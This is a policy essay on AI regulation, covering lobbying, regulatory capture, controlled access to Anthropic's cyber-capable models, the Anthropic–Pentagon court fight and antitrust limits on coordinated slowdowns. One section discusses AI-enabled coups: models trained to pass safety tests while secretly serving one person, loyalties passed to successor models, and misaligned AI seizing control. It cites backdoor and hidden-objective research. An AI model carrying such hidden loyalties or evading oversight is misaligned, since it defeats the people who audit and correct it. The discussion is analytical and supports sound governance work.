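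These sums don't show what the companies lobbied for. OpenAI's filing lists cybersecurity evaluations and oversight of model safety, but a company could lobby on either subject to strengthen a rule or weaken it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point and adds that spending doesn't prove a company got what it wanted. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying had been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

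Companies can shape rules without doing anything corrupt, because officials need technical advice and most of the people who can give it work for the companies or depend on them for access. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator on similar grounds. But private bodies also need technical advice, and they may need the companies' fees as well, so moving regulation to them doesn't remove the problem.

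Far more money went into the midterm elections, on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that favours light federal regulation, has received money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First favours stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on the condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

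| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in June. Sledge gives a slightly lower figure for that race, based on election filings, with the two networks spending a combined $21.3 million on it out of $50.7 million on primaries.

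Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

Election figures for the two main AI networks contradict the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, which Infobae reported. But many donors also give outside these networks. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and Brockman and his wife $50 million, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. These totals may include gifts to Leading the Future and money given for reasons unrelated to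 AI, so adding them to that group's spending would be misleading.

Opponents of regulation may also need less money than supporters. Supporters have to get a bill through both chambers and avoid a veto, while an opposing network can stop it by winning over a few senators.

### Whether the leading companies want strict rules

The leading companies have been inconsistent in supporting strict rules, which all of them should want if those rules reliably protected them from competition. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within 15 months OpenAI was lobbying against part of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). By 2025 the company was proposing that all federal requirements be voluntary. In September 2026 Altman was again calling for regulation and independent tests before release,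 the Los Angeles Times reported.

Brockman's donations are especially hard to reconcile with the argument. He gave Leading the Future $25 million, although strict rules would supposedly protect his company. He dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the network's role in defeating Bores. Andreessen's opposition fits the argument better, since venture capitalists invest in the young companies that expensive rules might keep out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks companies can pace themselves, but he has an obvious interest in more developers buying chips.

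Anthropic has been more consistent in supporting regulation, but its proposals don't clearly favour it over small rivals. Its June framework would exempt a start-up with $40 million in revenue. The embedded evaluators it wants for everyone would mainly add costs for OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford them, and OpenAI promised to accept evaluators before any law required it. Anthropic would still gain something because it has already paid to set up the system. Il Foglio is right that a voluntary precaution becomes less of a handicap once the law imposes it on competitors, but this also makes precautions easier to take.

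Brennan and colleagues at AI Now have almost the opposite worry. They expect the industry to support weak federal rules that stop states from passing stronger ones. They give the example of facial recognition in 2019, when many advocates wanted to ban police from using it. Several technology companies began to support regulation, and Washington state passed a Microsoft-backed law that relied on optional audits and consultation.

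Events in 2025 and 2026 fit this version of capture better than the argument that safety rules keep competitors out. State laws mostly require what the leading companies already do, the more demanding bills failed, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state rules. Weak rules don't keep competitors out, but they can protect the leading companies from public control. If they do, weakening the rules further to help small developers would leave the larger problem in place.

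### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence that regulation can strengthen large technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services.

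The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site's pages contacted. This let them compare the same sites before and after the GDPR deadline. One week after it, the sites used 15% fewer vendors on average. Three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline, so the GDPR almost certainly caused most of it. Small vendors lost more of their customers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

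| | One week after the deadline | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | Down 15% | Back to its earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | Up 17% | Back to its earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its users for consent, which suggests that website owners' choices caused the change. An owner worried about fines might reasonably keep a well-known vendor and drop an obscure one.

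The later results are less certain. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so part of the recovery would probably have happened anyway. Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and website owners may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw nobody was enforcing the law. Concentration might have stayed higher under strict enforcement. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it doesn't show whether customers paid more.

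The comparison with AI is weak in three respects. The GDPR applied to companies of every size, while the American frontier laws exempt most small developers. The GDPR also limited the sharing of data between companies, so a website owner could reduce the risk of a fine by using fewer vendors. A hospital that buys access to an AI model gains no such protection under SB 53 by choosing OpenAI over a start-up. Finally, the web had hundreds of vendors, whereas in early 2025 fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained models using more than 1.5×10^25 operations.

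A frontier law could still repeat the GDPR's effect if it made customers responsible for choosing a safe model. Hospitals and banks would then have a reason to prefer the best-known developers, even if a smaller company's model was just as safe. A certificate that protected a developer from lawsuits, as California's SB 813 proposed, could have a similar effect if small companies had to wait longer for one.

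### When an interested advocate is right

A company can profit from a rule that is still worth having. Yandle describes how restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the shortage raised lumber prices, and its profits rose by 81% in a year. Weyerhaeuser's profit is a reason to examine the restrictions closely, but it is not evidence of whether the owls needed the forest.

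The same is true of Amodei's warnings. Il Foglio objects that he didn't explain how he concluded that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast, and it would be equally good if Amodei had nothing to gain. METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack are also no weaker because Anthropic cites them.

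People with no market position to protect also want strict rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, now runs an advocacy organisation. He said in an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times that the companies' talk of caution was a way to dissipate the political will for action. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Legislators therefore have reasons to regulate the leading companies even if they discount everything those companies say.

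### Telling the two kinds of rule apart

Since motives are hard to prove, legislators should look at the details of a rule. Yandle lists several clues that private interests have shaped one, and three of them could appear in an AI law: a required technology, stricter limits for newcomers, and exemptions for what existing companies already have.

A rule that serves safety specifies a result and lets developers choose how to reach it. For example, it might require a company's monitors to catch 90 of 100 planted violations. A rule that required one leading company's monitoring software would force that company's rivals to copy or license it, even if they had something better. Security rules sometimes have to name specific controls, but any competent supplier should be able to provide those controls.

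Exemptions for existing models deserve more suspicion than exemptions for small companies. If a law required approval only for models released after a certain date, the leading companies could keep selling their old models while a newcomer waited for approval to release its first. An old model should have to meet the same standard as a new one with the same dangerous capability, with a reasonable period to comply.

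Legislators should also check how a rule's costs vary with company size. A shared fund for outside tests, free guidance for new developers and a deadline for every official decision would reduce richer companies' advantage without lowering the safety standard. If a leading company supports a testing requirement but opposes paying into the fund, it probably supports the requirement partly because it burdens rivals.

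Some clauses protect the leading companies by limiting what the government can do to them. A federal maximum on safety requirements, set at current industry practice, would do this, as would immunity for any developer that passes an audit. Small developers might benefit from both, so a law can help competition among AI companies and still leave the public with less power over all of them.

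## Limits on what leading companies may do with their lead

A developer with the strongest model has three kinds of power. It has market power if customers can't easily switch to another supplier, since it can then raise prices or make them buy its other products too. It controls who may use the model, on what terms and how soon. It can also use the model privately, for research, business or politics, while nobody else has anything as good.

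A rule that limits one of these powers can leave the others in place. If three developers had equally strong models, none would have much market power, but all three could refuse the same customer. The laboratory from the earlier example has no customers and so no market power, but it could use its model to break into a rival's computers.

### What safety duties leave out

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A company could shut a competitor out of a market, or help a president stay in office illegally, without causing any of these. Auditors would check whether the company followed its framework for preventing catastrophes, but the framework need not cover who gets a model first or what the company's executives may do with it. Safety duties can even add to a company's control over access, because somebody has to choose the users when graded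 access is used to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers.

Competition law limits market power mainly by punishing unfair ways of winning or keeping a monopoly. A company may lawfully have the best product, and American courts rarely force it to sell to someone it has refused.

In the weeks before 7 April 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine remotely. Anthropic said it had reported its three published examples to the software's maintainers, who had fixed them. But for a time a private company held ways into other people's computers that an intelligence agency would have wanted, and none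 of the frontier laws required it to tell anyone.

For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the flaw's description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches. A regulator could use the same method to hold a company to a dated record of what it knew, though the method can't show that the company listed everything it found.

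### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 partners for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and that participants were to share what they learned with the wider industry. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

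Anthropic chose the recipients itself, reasoning that their systems make up a very large part of what attackers could target. This was sensible, because a repair to Windows or Linux also protects people outside the project. But the first list of partners had one bank and no hospital, water company or power company. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged on 2 June that the first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

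Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the expanded project reached about one in a thousand of them.

Choosing who gets access by how many people depend on them favours large companies, which often have good defences already. Suppose the last place could go to either a bank with 100 million customers or a company that supplies software to waterworks serving 5 million people. The bank has an excellent security team, so access would cut its yearly chance of a disastrous attack by only 0.1 percentage points. The software supplier has two security engineers, and access would cut its chance by 4 percentage points. On average, giving the place to the bank would spare 100,000 people an attack each year, and giving it to the supplier would spare 200,000.

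Critics disagreed about whether the restriction was wise. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it with OpenAI's launch of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company also publicised safety worries while withholding the model. In the case of Mythos Preview, however, AISI's tests soon gave independent evidence that it could do things no earlier model had done. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* calls the project a cartel and warns that big companies could use talk of safety to exclude smaller ones. It still prefers the companies' informal coordination to waiting for Congress and regulators, because companies can adjust or reverse their own arrangements more easily. This is a fair argument for an emergency measure in April, but a weaker argument for a permanent system.

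The government later gained a say in who received the model. After the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" once the government approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Defenders abroad apparently had to wait longer.

### Discretion, published criteria and appeal

On 6 October Anthropic moved to a system with published criteria. Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers, each of which blocks fewer requests than the public version.

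| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

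Applicants now know what they have to prove. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states, for example, that a small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A water utility with no famous customers could apply for Defense Access without first getting Anthropic's attention.

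But Anthropic still writes the criteria, applies them and can change them. A refused applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and the published terms describe no appeal to an outsider. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, so applicants for that tier have to satisfy both Anthropic and the government. The AI company Imbue warned in *Towards guardrails, not guidelines* that if a few companies control a foundational technology, its users might have little recourse.

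Control over access can also become market power. An outside security company needs separate approval for each product it builds on these models, and it can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, already runs on Mythos 5.2. The restriction may have good security reasons, since a careless reseller could give criminals access, but it also means Anthropic decides how far its competitors in security software may use its best model.

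An independent appeal would reduce this conflict of interest. A panel could review the evidence in confidence and decide within, say, ten days. Any suspension would stay in force until then, so that a criminal couldn't keep access by appealing. The panel would sometimes admit the wrong people, and applicants would learn something about how to pass the checks. These drawbacks seem acceptable for the lower tiers, where a mistake does less damage.

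Independent allocation goes further, because an outside body would choose the recipients from the start. It makes most sense when places are scarce and only one company has such a model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for running the work in the medium term. Such a body would probably have been too slow for that month's emergency. If the government controlled it, a president could reward friendly companies with early access. A law could let the developer choose recipients for the first 60 days. After that, it could require published criteria, written reasons and an appeal, and bring in an outside allocator only if places were still scarce.

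### Whether a small group could use AI to seize power

Rules for access don't govern how a company uses its own models internally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of where this could lead. It argues that a very small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discussed the paper on the AXRP podcast in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

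Nobody can seize a country alone. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep working and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI could do these jobs and obeyed the plotters, they would need fewer people. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI company could train models that pass every safety test but secretly serve him, then wait until armies and ministries depend on them. Insiders could also keep to themselves a model that is far better than any person at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

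A model with a secret loyalty could also pass that loyalty on to a successor it helps build, and engineers who join the company later may never learn of it.

A plot is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose 100 people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 23%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. Plotters would also choose accomplices who were unlikely to talk, so the true chance could be lower.

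The argument holds only if AI can replace most of these people and governments put it in charge of weapons and administration. Neither is true in December 2026. Armies still consist mainly of people who can disobey an illegal order. But a company could plant a loyalty years before anyone used it, so it would be too late to start checking once AI runs an army.

Competition between developers is another reason for doubt, since rivals with models of similar strength could notice a plot or help a government resist it. This protection depends on their models staying similar in strength and under separate control. It could disappear if AI research speeds up enough for one company to pull far ahead, or if one government controls all the strongest models.

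The plotters might also fail to control their own AI. They would have to give it enormous power and could hardly ask independent evaluators to check it first, so a misaligned model might take control of the country. This risk gives a rational plotter good reason to hesitate, but it doesn't make an attempt safer for everyone else.

There is no public evidence that any developer has built a model with a secret political loyalty. But in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Inserting flaws on cue is much simpler than running a coup, but the result shows that passing ordinary safety training doesn't prove a model has no hidden instructions.

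The argument justifies precautions that impose little burden or would be useful anyway, but it is too speculative to justify giving officials sweeping control over AI companies. Such control would create its own danger of a coup by a head of state.

### Possible constraints and their costs

Six constraints could limit what the leading companies do with their lead. Only some of them are law.

| Constraint | Position in December 2026 | Main cost |
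|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal capabilities | Partly law in California; wider federal duties proposed | Secrets may reach rivals or thieves |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Voluntary | Models may refuse some legitimate work |
| Checks for hidden loyalties | Voluntary; no specific duty in the frontier statutes | Outsiders need very deep access |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California; national rule proposed | Leaks and mistaken accusations |
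| Separation from other businesses | Not in the frontier statutes or the main bills | Developers lose a source of money |
| Public computing resources | Planning is law in California; a federal pilot exists | Public money, and power for whoever allocates it |

Developers in California send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They don't have to disclose how far an unreleased model surpasses the public ones or which executives can use it. A better rule would require developers to tell a regulator in confidence when an internal model passes the best public model by a set margin at hacking, persuasion or AI research, and what they are using the model for. Developers would have to trust officials with valuable secrets, so the reports should leave out training methods.

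OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave. A law could require every large developer to publish such a document, apply the same rules to internal versions, and report any exceptions to the regulator. The rules could require models to refuse to help anyone take or keep power illegally. This would sometimes obstruct lawful police or military work, because a model can't easily distinguish a coup from a military exercise. Publishing the rules also doesn't prove that the model follows them.

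Checks for hidden loyalties address that problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which had only a customer's access to the model, failed. An evaluator therefore needs access to at least the weights and training data. The exercise was easier than a real inspection because no company was trying to mislead the teams. Apollo's work at OpenAI, on whether training rewarded subversion, is the current embedded project closest to such a check. It could be extended to cover whether anyone had trained a model to favour particular people.

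SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who discovers a model's hidden loyalty might not qualify, and might also have to argue that the loyalty could lead to a catastrophe as the law defines it. Extending protection to all staff and contractors, and to reports of any concealed change in whom a model obeys, would fix both problems. If this raised each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 20% in the plot known to five people, the chance of exposure would rise from 23% to 67%. Some reports will be wrong or reveal trade secrets, which is a reason to direct them to a regulator first.

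Separating model-building from other businesses would mainly limit market power. American law separated ordinary banking from much of investment banking in 1933, partly to remove conflicts of interest. A similar rule would affect Google most, because it builds Gemini, runs a search engine and rents computing to other developers, including Anthropic. A separate Gemini laboratory would lose Google's advertising revenue and might depend more on investors or government contracts. Separation would also not limit how the laboratory uses its own models internally. A milder rule would let one company keep all these businesses but bar its other businesses from using an unreleased model before outside customers can.

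Public computing would give universities and small companies some independence from the leading developers. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but building it depends on later funding. The federal government has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since January 2024. A modest public cluster couldn't produce a rival to Gemini or Claude, because frontier training costs too much. But it could let academics check developers' claims and study open-weight models, which also help offset the leading companies' power.

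### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon tried in 2026 to make Anthropic give up control over how the military used Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

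These limits were weaker than they sounded because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

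Two courts then reached different results under different statutes. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case rested on a lack of trust. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. The Washington majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

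The Washington ruling let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for it, but didn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive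 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters also can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. This is a serious argument, but the Pentagon could have addressed the concern by choosing another supplier, which nobody disputed it was free to do. Hegseth said that it had many to choose from.

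Several of the constraints above would have strengthened the state in this dispute. If the law had required Anthropic to serve every lawful customer on equal terms, the Pentagon could have demanded Claude without making threats. An access rule should therefore let a developer prohibit particular uses for all customers, as long as it publishes the prohibition and applies it consistently. Breaking up a leading company might also leave its successors less able to refuse the government, since a small firm can't easily survive losing its defence business. A government that built its own frontier model on public computers wouldn't need a supplier's consent, so a body independent of the president should allocate public computing.

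The Washington ruling poses a more immediate problem for rules on model behaviour. Under it, a company that trains a model to refuse help with an illegal seizure of power has arguably "manipulated" the model, and the Pentagon could exclude the company for that. National Law Review points out that the same reasoning could apply to an ordinary software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. If Congress requires models to refuse help with illegal seizures of power, it should also state that complying isn't a supply chain risk.

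Independent checks for hidden loyalties would have helped both sides. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might tamper with Claude, and an evaluator trusted by both could have examined the military version and watched for later changes. Whistleblower protection would have to cover officials and soldiers as well as Anthropic's staff, because only people inside the Pentagon could see whether it used a model for mass surveillance.

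These measures leave open who should decide whether the military may use AI for surveillance of citizens or for killing without human approval. Davidson and his co-authors' argument applies here because both tasks have until now needed many people who could refuse. A single company's contract is a poor safeguard, because the Pentagon can turn to a supplier with fewer scruples. Leicht describes the government and the leading laboratories as increasingly dependent on each other, which gives other suppliers a reason to accept uses that one company refuses. Congress could set limits by statute that apply to every supplier's models, and give its committees and the Pentagon's inspector general access to records of use. Until it does, it should at least protect a company's right to refuse a use without losing its unrelated business.

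## Safety agreements between rivals and competition law

Customers can leave a developer that slows down alone for safety, just as the Pentagon can replace Anthropic. The leading companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Together they earn $40 billion a year in profit. They split it equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one races, it gets $30 billion and the other gets $10 billion. Each developer's expected loss from a catastrophe is $15 billion if both race, $8 billion if only one does and $2 billion if neither does. The table shows profit minus expected loss, in billions of dollars.

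| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 18, B gets 18 | A gets 2, B gets 22 |
| A races | A gets 22, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A makes more by racing whatever B does. It gets $22 billion instead of $18 billion if B doesn't race, and $5 billion instead of $2 billion if B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get $5 billion each when they could have had $18 billion each. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry's position in these terms. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive gave much the same reason for dropping the company's pledge to pause.

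The result depends on the numbers. Slowing down alone cuts A's expected loss by $7 billion but costs it $10 billion in profit. A short pause that improved safety as much but cost less than $7 billion would be worth it, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back training for several weeks. A fine of more than $4 billion for racing would also make slowing down the better choice in every case.

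An agreement could give both companies $18 billion, but each could still gain $4 billion by secretly breaking it. Amodei therefore expects voluntary cooperation to work better if embedded evaluators can verify what each company does.

The same table could describe two oil producers deciding whether to pump less. Both would gain from a joint cut, but each is tempted to cheat, and competition law preserves that temptation because cheating keeps prices down. AI developers that agree to train fewer or weaker models are also restricting output, and they might profit from the agreement even if the models were harmless. If slowing down together saved each company $5 billion in computing costs, its profit would rise from $20 billion to $25 billion even with no catastrophe to prevent. A court therefore can't tell from the companies' gains whether safety was the real reason for the agreement.

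### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a 28 July count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%), with xAI conspicuously missing. The percentages are based on LinkedIn figures.

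OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling" because it said only that society "may need" to buy time. The cautious wording attracted people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary, so the signatures show wide support for preparing one but not for starting one.

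In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies should start working together voluntarily while legislation was under way, since laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the limits could cover the computing power used in training, how developers structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and might need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. He hoped to bring in China and other authoritarian states later.

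The heads of three rival developers supported Dario Amodei the same day, though they did not necessarily support the same policy. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse, but companies would still race internally and much of the alignment risk would remain. Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed with Amodei. On 30 November he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

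Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". This made the government support Amodei wanted less likely.

On 18 September four users of the companies' products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in San Francisco. They claim that Amodei's essay was an offer to restrict output and that his rivals' posts accepted it, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. The evidence of an agreement looks weak, since nobody said how much to slow down or for how long. If the companies had settled those details,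 the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

### Three agreements under American and European law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic could invite evaluators or delay its own training without violating it. Rivals may also generally lobby together for a law, including one that would make a slowdown compulsory.

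Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or simply restricting output, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow development for safety would seem to be making much the same argument.

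Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies would have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions.

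| Agreement | Sherman Act, section 1 | Article 101 | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Probably lawful if limited to technical facts | Probably lawful on the same condition | Discussing prices or release plans, or jointly cutting off a customer |
| Common safety test | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Probably lawful if newcomers can still enter and grow | A test that only members can pass, or a promise to stop after failing it |
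| Jointly delaying training | Possibly illegal per se | Close to the ban on limiting technical development | A long or general delay with no specific danger behind it |

Threat information includes the network addresses and patterns of questions that reveal distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. A single company may see too few suspicious accounts to recognise a campaign. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

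Antitrust concerns seem exaggerated where companies share only technical information. In 2014 federal antitrust officials said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But an agreement between companies to refuse a suspicious customer could be an illegal boycott. Companies would be safer sharing the evidence and then deciding separately whether to refuse the customer.

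Official guidance would help, because a researcher who finds a shared flaw can't wait months for the government to review a proposed conversation with a rival. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. According to Mondaq, the department is reportedly considering new ones. But new guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs, so the companies would still face some risk of a lawsuit.

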